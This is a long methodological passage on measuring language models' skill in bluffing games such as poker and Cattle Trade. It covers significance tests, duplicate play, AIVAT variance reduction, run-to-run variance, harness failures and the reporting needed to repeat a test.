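In PokerBattle, o3 finished 67 bb/100 ahead of Kimi K2, one of the weakest models. The gap is about 2.9 standard errors, which looks convincing for a single comparison but falls short of the Bonferroni threshold of 3.2 for all 36 pairs of the nine models. It would exceed that threshold if the standard deviation were 86 instead of 100, so the evidence that o3 was better than Kimi K2 depends on an uncertain estimate of the standard deviation.

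Correcting for multiple tests can also hide a real effect if the evaluator tests too many separate questions. Li and colleagues gave three language models a library of expert poker rules. The table compares the models' results with and without it.

| Model | Improvement in bb/100 (standard error) | Improvement divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 (3.3) | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.4 (5.3) | 2.4 |
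| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.3 (7.0) | 1.2 |

After a Bonferroni correction for three tests, none of the improvements is significant. But the average improvement is 9.4 bb/100 with a standard error of 3.1, which is strong evidence that the rules help in general. An evaluator who wants to know whether a method works should choose the average as the single comparison before the test begins.

Comparing two models requires a standard error for the difference between them, which can't be calculated from each model's error bar alone. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that this error depends on how the two models' results vary together, and therefore calculates it for every pair. Two models that play the same cards against the same opponent tend to be lucky or unlucky together, but when they play each other, one wins at the other's expense.

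### What a small test with no difference allows one to conclude

If a test finds no significant difference, the agents may be equal, or the test may have been too short. The confidence interval shows which differences remain possible. Burch and colleagues describe 28 matches between DeepStack and human players in which play continued until one side had all the chips. Each side won 14. The interval for DeepStack's true win rate runs from about 31% to 69%, so the tie rules out only a very one-sided contest. When they used their AIVAT method to remove much of the luck, they estimated DeepStack's win rate at 59%, with an interval of less than two points on either side, which is a clear advantage that the even score did not show.

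For the same reason, the phrase "statistical tie", which Spice and Watts used for the Claudico match, is misleading. The best single estimate of the professionals' advantage was 9 bb/100. Because that result was on the edge of significance, its interval ran from about zero to twice the estimate, so the true advantage could have been close to nothing or as large as 18 bb/100.

To show that two agents are about equally good, an evaluator has to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, and then show that the true difference is smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests. In the standard version, the evaluator checks whether a 90% confidence interval lies within the chosen limits. If the two agents are equal, the evaluator needs about 860 games for an 80% chance of showing that the win rate is within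 5 points of 50%, and about 5,400 games to show that it is within 2 points.

The same caution applies to an agent that never lies during a test. If an agent tells the truth at all 100 chances to lie, its true rate of lying could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of chances, so an evaluator would need about 3,000 chances without a lie to show that the agent lies less than once in a thousand. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the test.

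## How can the luck of the deal be taken out of the score?

An evaluator can shrink the standard error without playing more games by removing some of the luck from the score. Statisticians call this variance reduction if it leaves the expected score unchanged. The simplest method is to give both agents the same cards. More complex methods estimate how much luck affected the score in each deal and subtract that estimate.

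### Duplicate play

In duplicate play, the organiser deals every hand twice. The agents swap seats and cards for the second deal, and the organiser averages the two results.

Suppose agents A and B play Kuhn poker, with A in the first seat holding a queen and B in the second holding a king. A checks, calls B's bet and loses two chips. The organiser then replays the deal with the seats swapped, so B has the queen and A has the king. B also checks, but folds to A's bet, so A wins one chip. Over the two hands, A loses one chip, or half a chip per hand. The first hand alone would have put A two chips behind, mostly because A had the worse card.

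Some luck remains in that half chip. If both agents follow the same equilibrium strategy and call with a queen one time in three, they are equally good, and A called and B folded only by chance. On this deal, the results of two such agents differ 4/9 of the time. Over all deals, if both play the equilibrium in which the first player never bets, duplicate play still cuts the variance (the square of the standard deviation) to about a sixth of its usual value.

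The gain is smaller in longer games. Billings and Kan point out that once the agents act differently, especially when one folds where the other continued, the rest of the hand is no longer comparable. In hold'em, one agent may see all five shared cards while the other folds after three.

An agent must not remember the first deal when it plays the second, or it will know its opponent's cards. Programs can be reset between deals but people can't, so Billings and Kan rule out duplicate play for testing a single human. The Claudico match avoided this problem by using two professionals at once. With a language model, the first deal must be left out of the prompt for the second, so a harness that carries memories between sessions would spoil the comparison.

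Early computer poker competitions used duplicate play. Littman and Zinkevich, in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, describe matches of 1,000 hands that the programs played twice with the seats reversed, with a reset after every match. Over 40,000 hands, the winner, Hyperborean, beat the runner-up, BluffBot, by 0.051 small bets per hand, with a standard error of 0.017. (A small bet is the fixed bet size in the early rounds of limit hold'em.) Billings and Kan measured a standard deviation of 4.7 small bets per hand in one match between programs and give 6 as typical. Those figures would imply a standard error of 0.023 to 0.030 over 40,000 independent hands. On this rough comparison, duplicate play gave the same precision as about two or three times as many hands without it.

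Twenty years later, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used the method for the poker test in Game Arena. Each pair of language models plays a shuffled sequence of 100 hands, then plays it again with seats and cards exchanged. The 20,000 hands per pair therefore come from 10,000 deals. Since the models can study their opponent's earlier hands within a sequence, the two playings diverge more as they go on, even though the cards are the same. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues knew of no earlier poker benchmark for language models that used duplicate play, although *SpinGPT* (2025) had reported a 10,000-hand duplicate match between two versions of its model.

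### DIVAT

Billings and Kan's DIVAT (Darse's "Ignorant Value Assessment Tool"), built for two-player limit hold'em, scores the players' decisions instead of the outcome. After the hand, with all the cards face up, it works out how two "honest" players, who bet strong hands, fold weak ones and never bluff, would have bet each round. It then scores the players on the difference between this baseline and what they actually did, based on each player's fair share of the pot.

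In Billings and Kan's example, Alfred holds an ace and a king, and Betty holds a seven and a six. With one card to come, Alfred will win with 40 of the 44 possible cards. Betty calls his bet anyway, gets one of the other four cards, and wins 11 small bets from him. DIVAT still scores Alfred 1.46 small bets ahead, because he got extra money into the pot when he was the favourite and Betty should have folded. The last round doesn't lower his score, because the honest baseline would have lost just as much in it.

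Billings and Kan tested DIVAT on a match between a program that always calls and one that always raises. Neither has an advantage, but after 100,000 hands one was 2,600 small bets ahead. DIVAT's estimate of the gap was about 90 small bets. It reduced the variance by a factor of 5.5, so an evaluator would need 5.5 times fewer hands for the same precision. However, somebody has to design the honest baseline, and DIVAT's suits only one form of poker.

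### AIVAT step by step

AIVAT, the "action-informed value assessment tool" of Burch and colleagues, needs no honest baseline. It needs a value estimate, which is a guess at how much a player will win on average from a given position. The estimate usually comes from a program that has played the game against itself. The evaluator then goes through the finished hand:

1. At each deal of cards, take the value estimate for the cards that came.
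2. Work out the average estimate over all the cards that could have come, weighted by their probabilities.
3. Subtract the average from the estimate. The difference is the luck of that deal.
4. Do the same for each random choice by a player whose strategy the evaluator knows. If a program bluffs one time in three, for instance, its opponent is lucky or unlucky in whether the bluff comes this time.
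5. Subtract all this luck from the actual result.

In symbols, if event *a* happens and each possible event *b* has probability *p*(*b*) and estimated value *v*(*b*), then

luck = *v*(*a*) − Σ *p*(*b*) *v*(*b*)

Since *a* happens with probability *p*(*a*), the average luck is Σ *p*(*a*) *v*(*a*) − Σ *p*(*b*) *v*(*b*). The two sums are the same, so the average is zero. Subtracting the luck therefore doesn't change the expected score, however inaccurate the evaluator's value estimates *v* are, as long as the probabilities are right.

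Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006) developed the theory behind this in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*. They separate the parts of a game whose probabilities the evaluator knows, such as the draw of a card, from the parts that are unknown, such as a human's reasoning. They show that the resulting score is unbiased, meaning right on average, even if the evaluator's beliefs about values are wrong, and that it is as precise as possible if those beliefs are correct.

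### A worked example

Suppose a language model plays Kuhn poker from the first seat against a program in the second seat. The program follows the equilibrium strategy, so after a check it always bets a king and bluffs with a jack one time in three. The value estimate for each deal is the model's average result on that deal under equilibrium play. Over all six deals, these estimates average −1/18, or about −0.06. The model checks first in each of these four hands.

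| Model's card | Program's card | What happens after the check | Result | Luck of the deal | Luck of the program's choice | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | Jack | Program checks | +1 | +1.39 | −0.33 | −0.06 |
| Jack | King | Program bets, model folds | −1 | −0.94 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Queen | King | Program bets, model folds | −1 | −1.28 | 0 | +0.28 |
| Queen | Jack | Program bluffs, model folds | −1 | +0.72 | −0.67 | −1.06 |
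| **Average** | | | **−0.50** | **−0.03** | **−0.25** | **−0.22** |

In the first hand, a king against a jack is worth 4/3 chips to the model on average, 1.39 more than the average deal. The program could then have bluffed, earning the model two chips, but it checked, earning the model one. Weighted by their probabilities, these two outcomes average 4/3 chips, so the check was bad luck for the model, worth a third of a chip. Removing both kinds of luck from the result of +1 leaves −0.06.

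The second hand has the same corrected result as the first, although the model won one and lost the other. In both, the model followed the equilibrium strategy. The last two hands differ because the model folded a queen each time, which saved money against the king but gave up a winning hand against the jack.

The next table shows how many hands give the same precision as 1,000 uncorrected hands, if the model also follows the equilibrium strategy and never bets first.

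| Correction | Standard deviation, chips per hand | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 1,000 |
| Deal, with a backwards estimate (king −1, queen 0, jack +1) | 1.87 | 2,520 |
| Deal, with a crude estimate (king +1, queen 0, jack −1) | 0.78 | 440 |
| Deal, with the exact estimate | 0.47 | 160 |
| Deal and program's choices, with the exact estimate | 0.38 | 107 |

In the backwards estimate, a king counts as the worst card. Correcting with this estimate keeps the score right on average but makes it noisier than the uncorrected score. The crude estimate uses only the model's own card, but it reduces the number of hands needed by more than half.

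Full AIVAT has one more step. The model can't see the program's card, so it would have acted the same way whichever card the program held. The evaluator can therefore average the result over all the cards the program might have had, weighted by how likely it was to play them that way. After a bet, the program has a king three times in four. If the model calls with a queen, it scores ¾ × (−2) + ¼ × 2 = −1, whichever card the program actually held. A fold also scores −1, so no noise is left in this example.

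### How many hands AIVAT saves

If AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to a third, an evaluator needs about a ninth as many hands for the same precision. In Burch and colleagues' tests with poker programs, AIVAT cut it by 68% even with a rough value estimate, which saves about nine hands in ten. In DeepStack's matches against professionals, AIVAT used DeepStack's own, better estimates and cut the standard deviation by 85%, making the result as precise as one from 44 times as many hands without AIVAT.

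Such a large correction can reverse the apparent result. DeepStack lost about 9 bb/100 to Dmitry Lesnoy over 3,000 hands, with a 95% interval of ±75, but after the correction it was ahead by 41 ± 14. After the correction, DeepStack led all 11 professionals who finished their 3,000 hands, ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

How much AIVAT reduces the noise in the score depends on how well its value estimates fit the players. Burch and colleagues tested it in Leduc hold'em, a small research game, using equilibrium values and knowing only one player's strategy. AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8% when both players followed the equilibrium, but by 75% when only one did and the other called or raised at random.

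Published figures for language models also vary. Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT cut the standard deviation threefold on their poker benchmark. Li and colleagues, who tested the expert poker rules there, estimate that 5,000 corrected hands are as informative as about 150,000 raw ones, which would have cost between $10,500 and $45,000 for each model. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports that variance fell by a factor of between 24 and 86, with a median of 54, across 71,439 hands played by 15 language-model agents.

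*AV-AIVAT* also combines the correction with a confidence interval that evaluators can check after every hand. The corrected scores took a median of about 57 hands to measure a win rate to within half a big blind per hand, while no raw score reached that precision in the 4,000 to 5,000 hands available. That is a coarse target, equal to 50 big blinds per 100 hands. The interval also relies on an approximation that works best in long matches. In resampled data, it gave false positives for about 12% of the corrected runs, compared with the intended 5%. Stopping early on this basis is better for screening agents than for deciding close contests.

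### Why a language model's own choices keep their luck

To correct the score for chance in a player's choice, the evaluator needs the probability of every action the player could have taken. A poker program can output these probabilities, such as a 30% chance of betting in a given position. But a language model writes a chain of reasoning before it names an action, so the probability of that action is a sum over all the chains it might have written, which nobody can calculate directly.

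The evaluator could ask the model for its move many times in the same position and use the average value of the answers. This correction would also average zero, because the extra answers come from the same distribution as the real one. But 20 extra answers per decision would require about 20 times as many model calls, which defeats the purpose of playing fewer hands.

This gap may matter little against a program with a known strategy. Averaging over the program's possible cards already removes some of the noise from the model's decisions, and language models don't randomize their actions much anyway.

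When two language models play each other, the evaluator knows neither strategy and can correct only for the luck of the deal. In Burch and colleagues' no-limit tests, that correction alone cut the standard deviation by just 18%, which reduces the hands needed for the same precision by about a third. Duplicate play is a sensible choice for such matches because it requires neither knowledge of the players' strategies nor a value estimate.

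### Choosing the estimate after seeing the cards

The proof that luck averages zero works only if the evaluator chose the value estimate without looking at the hands it will correct. Suppose a log of 100 Kuhn hands contains 20 in which the model held a jack against a king, when about 17 would be expected. An evaluator who has seen this could value that deal at −30 chips and every other deal at zero. The estimates average −5 over the six deals, so the correction adds 25 chips to each of the 20 hands and takes 5 from each of the other 80. This raises the model's score by one chip per hand. Valuing the deal at +30 would lower the score by the same amount.

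This crude trick would also make the score very noisy, which might reveal it. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed that a more flexible estimate can avoid this noise. They used the 10,000 published hands that the poker program Pluribus played with 13 professionals. Pluribus's action probabilities aren't public, so they could correct only for the luck of the deals. They gave every position its own adjustable value and tuned the values by computer to fit the log of those hands.

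When Kim and Sandholm tuned the values to make the results as consistent as possible, all 14 players appeared to win by more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because they were winning from one another. They then tuned the values for statistical significance and produced two estimates for every player, one "proving" that the player had won and the other that the player had lost, each with a p-value below 10⁻⁶². (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) A reader shown only one of these analyses would see a tiny error bar and a method proven to be unbiased.

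Kim and Sandholm's remedy is to finalize the value estimate before seeing the evaluation data. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they stress that the original Pluribus results were correct. *AV-AIVAT* relaxes the rule slightly by allowing the estimate to be updated from earlier hands during a match, as long as no hand influences its own correction. For a benchmark, the simplest safeguard is to publish the estimate, or a digital fingerprint of it, before play starts.

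The same paper reports a 43% saving in hands from a separate method. Kim and Sandholm trained a value estimator that also outputs its uncertainty, then gave less weight to the hands where it was less certain. This cut the standard error from 9.9 to 7.5 bb/100, which is equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands. But the standard error without any correction was 8.8, so the saving over the raw results is only about 27%. The AIVAT analysis by Pluribus's developers, who knew its strategy, had a standard error of 2.5.

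Weighting can also make the score wrong on average. For example, if the estimate is less certain for big pots and a player does badly in them, that player's weighted score will be too high. Kim and Sandholm estimated a small bias of 0.3 bb/100 for their main method, but about 8 bb/100 for two alternatives in their appendix, nearly ten times the reduction in the standard error. An evaluator using this method should therefore also report the unweighted score.

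### From cards and dice to conversation

Card and dice games suit these methods because the rules fix the probability of every deal or roll, and programs can learn value estimates through self-play. In liar's dice, an evaluator can average over every roll a player might have had. Coup and Cheat have known decks, but a good value estimate would require training a strong program for each game.

The corrections can also apply to quantities other than winnings. Burch and colleagues used them to estimate the chance of winning a whole match, and Kim and Sandholm describe AIVAT as a way to estimate any quantity that a finished game determines. Whether a bluff succeeds is one such quantity. If a model opens by betting with a jack in Kuhn poker, the equilibrium program folds two-thirds of its queens and none of its kings, so the bluff succeeds one time in three. The evaluator can record 1/3 for each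 such bluff instead of 1 for a fold and 0 for a call. In hold'em, where the chance of a fold varies, the average would then depend on when the model chose to bluff, not on which cards the opponent happened to hold.

In Werewolf, the random assignment of roles most resembles a deal, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' role-by-role ratings already account for it. Most of the remaining luck comes from the conversation, such as whether one villager happens to voice a suspicion before another changes the subject. To correct for that luck, an evaluator would need to know what else the villager might have said, how likely each alternative was, and how much each would have changed the werewolves' chances. Nobody has a trusted way to estimate those chances from a conversation. A language model could guess them, and if the probabilities of the alternative remarks were right, even bad guesses would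 leave the score unbiased, but they could add more noise than they remove, like the backwards estimate in Kuhn poker. Duplicate play doesn't help much, because a replay with the same roles can become a different conversation after the first sentence. Evaluators of these games therefore still depend mainly on large numbers of games.

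## Why do repeated runs of the same test disagree?

Suppose a model wins 55% of all 1,000 games in one run of a test, but only 48% when the evaluator repeats the run a month later. If the games are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so luck would rarely produce a gap of seven. More likely, something that stayed the same within each run differed between the two, such as the model version. Playing more games in either run would not have averaged out that difference.

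### Which differences average out

| Source of variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| The deal | More games, with new cards each time |
| Seating | More games, if the players change seats |
| The model's random sampling | More games |
| Opponents' random choices | More games |
| Memory carried between games | More runs, each starting with an empty memory |
| Prompt wording | More runs, with different wordings |
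| Reasoning effort | Nothing: each setting needs its own result |
| Harness errors | More games for isolated errors, more runs for a slow server, neither for a bug in every run |
| Changes to a model on a provider's servers | More runs, on different dates |

More runs show how much a factor affects the results only if that factor varies between runs. Ten runs with one prompt don't show how the model would do with another, and the deception scores Costa and Vicente measured changed a good deal when they shortened their prompt.

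Random sampling adds noise, and it can also affect strategy. A language model picks each word from a weighted list, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. At a low temperature, a model that should bluff one time in three may repeat its most likely move and never bluff. Li and colleagues ran their poker tests at a temperature of 1.0, which the models' extended-reasoning mode required. *CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026) used 0.1 for a four-player game of auctions and bluffing.

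It can be hard to tell which source of variation matters most. Müller and Müller suggest that the order of the deck matters more than the seat. The best model's scores had a standard deviation of 4,026 points, while strong models had no consistent advantage in any seat. But this compares a spread in points with differences in win rates, and the spread also reflects the opponents' play and the model's own choices. Replaying the same decks with the players in different seats would be a better test.

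For *R* runs of *n* games each, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_run / *R* + σ²_game / (*R* × *n*)

Here σ_run is the standard deviation of the true win rate from one run to another, and σ_game is the standard deviation of a single game, about 50 percentage points in an even contest. Suppose σ_run is 4 points. One run of 1,000 games then has a standard error of 4.3 points, and extending it to 10,000 games only reduces this to 4.0. The average of ten runs of 100 games each has a standard error of 2.0.

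### Hands in the same session

The same problem arises within a run when games are grouped into sessions. In the main tournament of *Poker Arena*, seven models played 1,000 hands in 50 sessions of 20. Within a session, chips carried over from hand to hand, the blinds rose tenfold, and the models could rewrite their notes after every hand. A model that misjudged an opponent on the third hand might still be acting on that mistake on the fifteenth. So 20 hands from one session usually provide less information than 20 hands from separate sessions.

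Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of hands per session and *ρ* is the within-session correlation, which measures how alike two hands from the same session tend to be. The effective sample size is the number of independent hands that would give an equally precise estimate, and it equals the total number of hands divided by the design effect. If *ρ* is 0.05 and each session has 20 hands, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The 1,000 hands then give the same precision as about 513 independent hands, and the true standard error is 40% larger than the usual formula gives.

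| Within-session correlation | Effective hands, 50 sessions of 20 | Effective hands, 10 sessions of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 840 | 503 |
| 0.05 | 513 | 168 |
| 0.2 | 208 | 48 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 |

Even a weak correlation between hands in the same session matters when sessions are long. With a correlation of 0.05, 50 sessions give no more information than 1,000 independent hands, however many hands each session contains.

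The formula assumes that every hand varies equally, which is not true when the blinds rise. A simpler approach is to treat each session as one result and resample whole sessions:

1. Draw 50 sessions at random from the 50 played, allowing repeats.
2. Add up each model's chips over the sessions drawn. Keep all seven results from a session together, because one player's gain is another's loss.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the totals.

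In *Poker Arena*, Claude Opus 4.6 finished first with a gain of 15,730 chips (95% interval 6,720 to 26,351). Grok 4 came second with 3,705, but its interval includes zero. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues likewise resample whole 100-hand sequences. With duplicate play, an evaluator should also keep the two playings of each deck together when resampling. Otherwise the interval will be too wide, because it will include luck that the second playing cancelled.

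### Splitting the variance

Resampling sessions still assumes that the sessions are independent. *Poker Arena* states that every session began with an empty memory, but it also attributes Claude's play in its biggest win, 3,475 chips in session 38, to notes built up over earlier sessions. The model versions also changed during the 27 days of play.

The paper lists the result of every session, so a reader can treat the tournament as five runs of ten sessions. The table gives the chips won by four of the seven models.

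| Sessions | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | +655 | −315 | +275 | −530 |
| 11–20 | +3,140 | −460 | +801 | −2,988 |
| 21–30 | +7,207 | −1,920 | +1,710 | −4,640 |
| 31–40 | +5,993 | −415 | −546 | −3,105 |
| 41–50 | −1,265 | +2,050 | +1,465 | −1,295 |

Claude led each of the first four blocks but came fifth in the last, which GPT-5.4 won. An evaluator who had run only the last ten sessions would have reported a different winner.

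To see whether the blocks differ by more than luck, an evaluator can split the variance of Claude's results. Within blocks, the variance of a single session is about 445,000 (a standard deviation of 667 chips). If the blocks differed only by luck, the variance of their ten-session averages would be a tenth of that, or 44,500. The actual variance of those averages is about 125,600. The difference, about 81,100, is the estimated variance between blocks (a standard deviation of 285 chips per session).

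Five blocks give only a rough estimate. By a standard test, an excess this large would occur about 4% of the time if the sessions were independent. Another sign of a change is that Claude never won or lost more than 270 chips in the last ten sessions, after doing so in 21 of the first 40. The cause could be the memory, a new model version or different play by the opponents, or the pattern could be a coincidence that stands out only in hindsight. Using blocks instead of sessions as the unit raises the standard error of Claude's total from about 5,100 chips to 7,900. With so few blocks, the 95% interval then includes zero, so Claude's lead is less certain than the published interval suggests.

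### Illegal moves and late replies

Harnesses differ in how they handle illegal and late replies. *Poker Arena*'s harness folds for any model that takes longer than 120 seconds. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues allow an hour per action and one retry after an illegal move. After that, their harness checks if checking is legal and folds otherwise. A reader of the log could mistake a forced fold for caution, or a forced check with a king for a trap.

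A bluff can also come from the harness instead of the model. In Müller and Müller's game, players make face-down offers of money cards, some of which are worth nothing. If a model offers cards it doesn't hold and fails again on a retry, the harness picks the cards, so an evaluator who counts bluffs should leave those offers out. Formatting failures affected fewer than 1% of each model's replies in that study, so they don't explain the ranking.

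Failures are more common in chess when the harness doesn't list the legal moves. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game, while the best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2. *ChessArena* (2025) found that a player that chose moves at random won mostly because its opponents forfeited.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) suggests how much unfinished games can affect a score. DeepSeek R1 won 32% of its games against a random player, and only 62% of its games reached a normal end. When the researchers combined R1 with two copies of GPT-4.1 mini and had GPT-4.1 merge their answers, every game finished and the win rate rose to 63%. Some of the gain may have come from better moves, but unfinished games probably account for much of the original low score.

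In a bluffing game, such failures can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose A wins 55% of the games it finishes against B, but A forfeits 12% of all their games and B never forfeits. A's overall win rate is 0.88 × 55%, or about 48%, so B appears to be the better player. Dropping the forfeited games can introduce a different error. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' chess games, weaker models made most of their illegal moves later in the game, when they were often already losing, so dropping those games would make a weak model look stronger than it is.

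*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation*, published in 2025, handles the two problems together. It estimates the chance that a match ends early, through a timeout or repeated invalid moves, and separately estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss in a valid match. Both estimates draw on the same small set of skills, which matter to different degrees in different games. The framework produces one measure of reliability (avoiding failures) and another of proficiency (winning valid games).

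The framework's data cover 57 models, 30 games and about 38,000 matches, some with human players. They come from a platform that Guertler, Cheng and colleagues built for online text-based games between models and people (*TextArena*, 2025). In a bluffing test, only proficiency could reflect skill at misleading an opponent, but it also includes every other skill the game requires.

### CoupVisor: more seeds would not have helped

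In *CoupVisor*, Huynh (2026) tested a program that watches a game of Coup, estimates the chance that each claim is true, and advises whether to challenge it. The test used five seeds (starting numbers for a computer's random choices) and two groups of scripted opponents, one mostly aggressive and the other mostly honest. Each combination of seed and group had 50 games, for a total of 500.

Huynh scored the advice using F1, which combines the share of recommended challenges that were right with the share of false claims that the program caught. A perfect score is 1. The average over the ten combinations was 0.424, with a 95% interval from 0.336 to 0.511. But the program scored 0.564 against the aggressive group and 0.283 against the honest one, both outside that interval.

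By these numbers, the type of opponent accounts for about 99% of the variance among the ten combinations, and the seeds for about 1%. More seeds would only give a more precise average of two very different results. Against honest players the program has few lies to catch, so its mistaken challenges weigh more heavily in its score. The two separate scores are more useful than their average, but neither predicts how the program would do against players who adapt.

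Huynh also states that the settings behind the published results, for both the probability estimates and the challenge thresholds, predate those in the paper. A researcher who uses exactly the settings in the paper should therefore expect different numbers.

### Cattle Trade: 33 games, then 242

A larger version of a test often differs in more than the number of games. The first version of *CATTLE TRADE*, a workshop paper, reports on 33 games with six language models that it calls frontier models. Müller and Müller's later version has 242 games with three programs that follow fixed rules and seven "cost-efficient" models, which played at low reasoning effort.

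The abstract of the first version reports that success was associated with higher offers in trades and more frequent use of the "buy-right", which lets an auctioneer pay to keep the card, but it gives no ranking. In the later version, rank was more closely associated with efficient spending than with the amount spent. The buy-right result partly held up. Its use has a rank correlation of about 0.64 with the ratings of the seven language models, but seven models are too few to be sure.

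The later ranking also shows how little 33 games could have settled. It uses 98 of the 242 games, with 47 to 50 for most of the language models. The table gives the TrueSkill ratings of the six models that played that many, with margins of three standard deviations, and their wins in a separate set of 28 games each against the rule-based programs. (Four of each model's 28 games count towards both columns.)

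| Model | Rating in 98 games | Wins in 28 games against programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 ± 3.3 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 ± 2.9 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.9 ± 2.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 ± 2.7 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 ± 2.8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 ± 2.9 | 0 |

The top two and the bottom two are the same in both columns, but DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 Nano change places because of a single win. Even with nearly 50 games per model, the ratings separate the top of the table from the bottom but not most models ranked next to each other. If the first version also had four players per game, each of its six models played only about 22 games.

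The change in the main finding could come from the extra games, the different models or the new settings. To find out which, researchers would have to rerun the original six models under the later settings.

### What others need to repeat a test

Nobody can repeat a test exactly once a provider has changed or withdrawn the model. Other researchers can still run a comparable test and check whether the new result falls within the expected range, if the original report includes:

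- the exact model versions and the dates of play (Li and colleagues warn that later updates may change their results)
- the temperature, reasoning effort and length limits, even where these are a provider's defaults, as in Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' tests, because defaults can change
- the full prompts, what the model could remember, and when the harness cleared its memory
- the opponents, the seating plan and the seeds for the deals
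- the number of runs, sessions and games, and which of these the error bars treat as independent
- the rules for illegal and late replies, how often each model triggered them, and the results with and without the affected games.

Complete logs are even better, since others can recompute the results without paying for new games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues released their complete logs, harness and prompts.

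Inconsistent labels can also make a result hard to interpret. *Poker Arena* includes a separate test of memory, with ten pairs of short sessions for each of three models. GPT-5.4 won about 115 more chips per session in condition A than in condition B, but the difference was not significant. The main text describes A as the condition with memory, while the table of session results labels it "no memory", so readers can't tell whether memory appeared to help or hurt GPT-5.4.

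## What have language models done in bluff-or-call games?

In Cattle Trade, a four-player card game that Müller and Müller adapted for language models, the two strongest models bluffed least. Players collect sets of four matching animal cards, partly at auction and partly by challenging one another. A challenger offers money cards face down to an opponent who holds the same animal. Some money cards are worth nothing, and the opponent can see how many cards there are but not their values. The opponent can take the money unseen and give up the animal, or make a face-down counteroffer. After a counteroffer, the players swap the money, and whoever offered more wins the animal. A challenger can therefore bluff by offering only worthless cards, which wins the animal if the opponent accepts but loses to any counteroffer with money in it.

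The table covers the 98 games behind the study's ranking. The three agents in italics are scripts.

| Agent | Rating | Offers with no money in them | Hidden offers accepted | Points scored per coin spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 8.8% | 36.3% | 1.77 |
| *TrackerAgent* | 28.7 | 27.0% | 0.0% | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 7.0% | 32.1% | 1.46 |
| *SetRaceAgent* | 27.3 | 23.0% | 34.8% | 1.46 |
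| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 15.7% | 44.3% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.9 | 17.0% | 45.1% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 15.2% | 28.6% | 0.74 |
| *EconomyAgent* | 22.1 | 30.6% | 14.8% | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 15.6% | 26.4% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 25.7% | 51.1% | 0.23 |

TrackerAgent records every card and payment it has seen, estimates how much money each opponent has, and bids just above that. SetRaceAgent pursues any animal set it could still complete, and EconomyAgent limits its spending. TrackerAgent finished above six of the seven models and SetRaceAgent above five. Their lead over the bottom four models is larger than luck would usually produce. The differences between these two scripts and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played only 14 games, could be due to luck.

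### Why more bluffing did not bring more wins

Among the seven models, those that bluffed more tended to have lower ratings (rank correlation −0.68). With the scripts included, the correlation weakens to −0.32, because TrackerAgent and SetRaceAgent bluffed about three times as often as the two best models and still did well. How often an agent bluffs is therefore a weak predictor of its strength in this game.

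One reason is that a worthless offer works only if the opponent accepts it. TrackerAgent never accepted a hidden offer, so no worthless offer could beat it while it had money for a counteroffer. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite accepted about half of the hidden offers it received. Choosing the right opponent matters more than bluffing often. Gemini 3 Flash was selective, offering nothing to opponents who had run out of money and 500 coins or more to rich opponents who held valuable animals.

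The bluffing rate is also a poor measure of deception here. A worthless offer can win without fooling anyone if the opponent has no money, because the opponent can at best tie it and the challenger wins after three ties. Some of these bluffs are also forced, since an agent that has spent all its money can offer only worthless cards. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which overbid more than any other agent, repeatedly made challenges after running out of money, which probably inflated its rate. But the rate leaves out an offer of one ten and three worthless cards, which also looks bigger than it is.

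Spending efficiency, measured as points scored per coin, has a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ranking of the ten agents. Müller and Müller conclude that success is associated more with strategic coherence, and spending efficiency in particular, than with any single skill. But the correlation is partly built in, because the agent with the most points wins and efficiency is points divided by coins, so winners would tend to look efficient however they played.

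Another measure in the study, which doesn't depend on the final score, compares what the winner of a countered challenge paid with the least that would have won. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, two of the weakest models, wasted the least money by this measure, and the two strong scripts wasted more than Gemini 3 Flash. Careful bargaining was therefore not enough to do well. The stronger agents seem to have gained more from buying the right cards, because the final score is the total value of an agent's complete sets multiplied by the number of sets. Three mid-value sets worth a total of 1,250 score 3,750, which is more than the 3,600 scored by the two most valuable sets, worth a total of 1,800.

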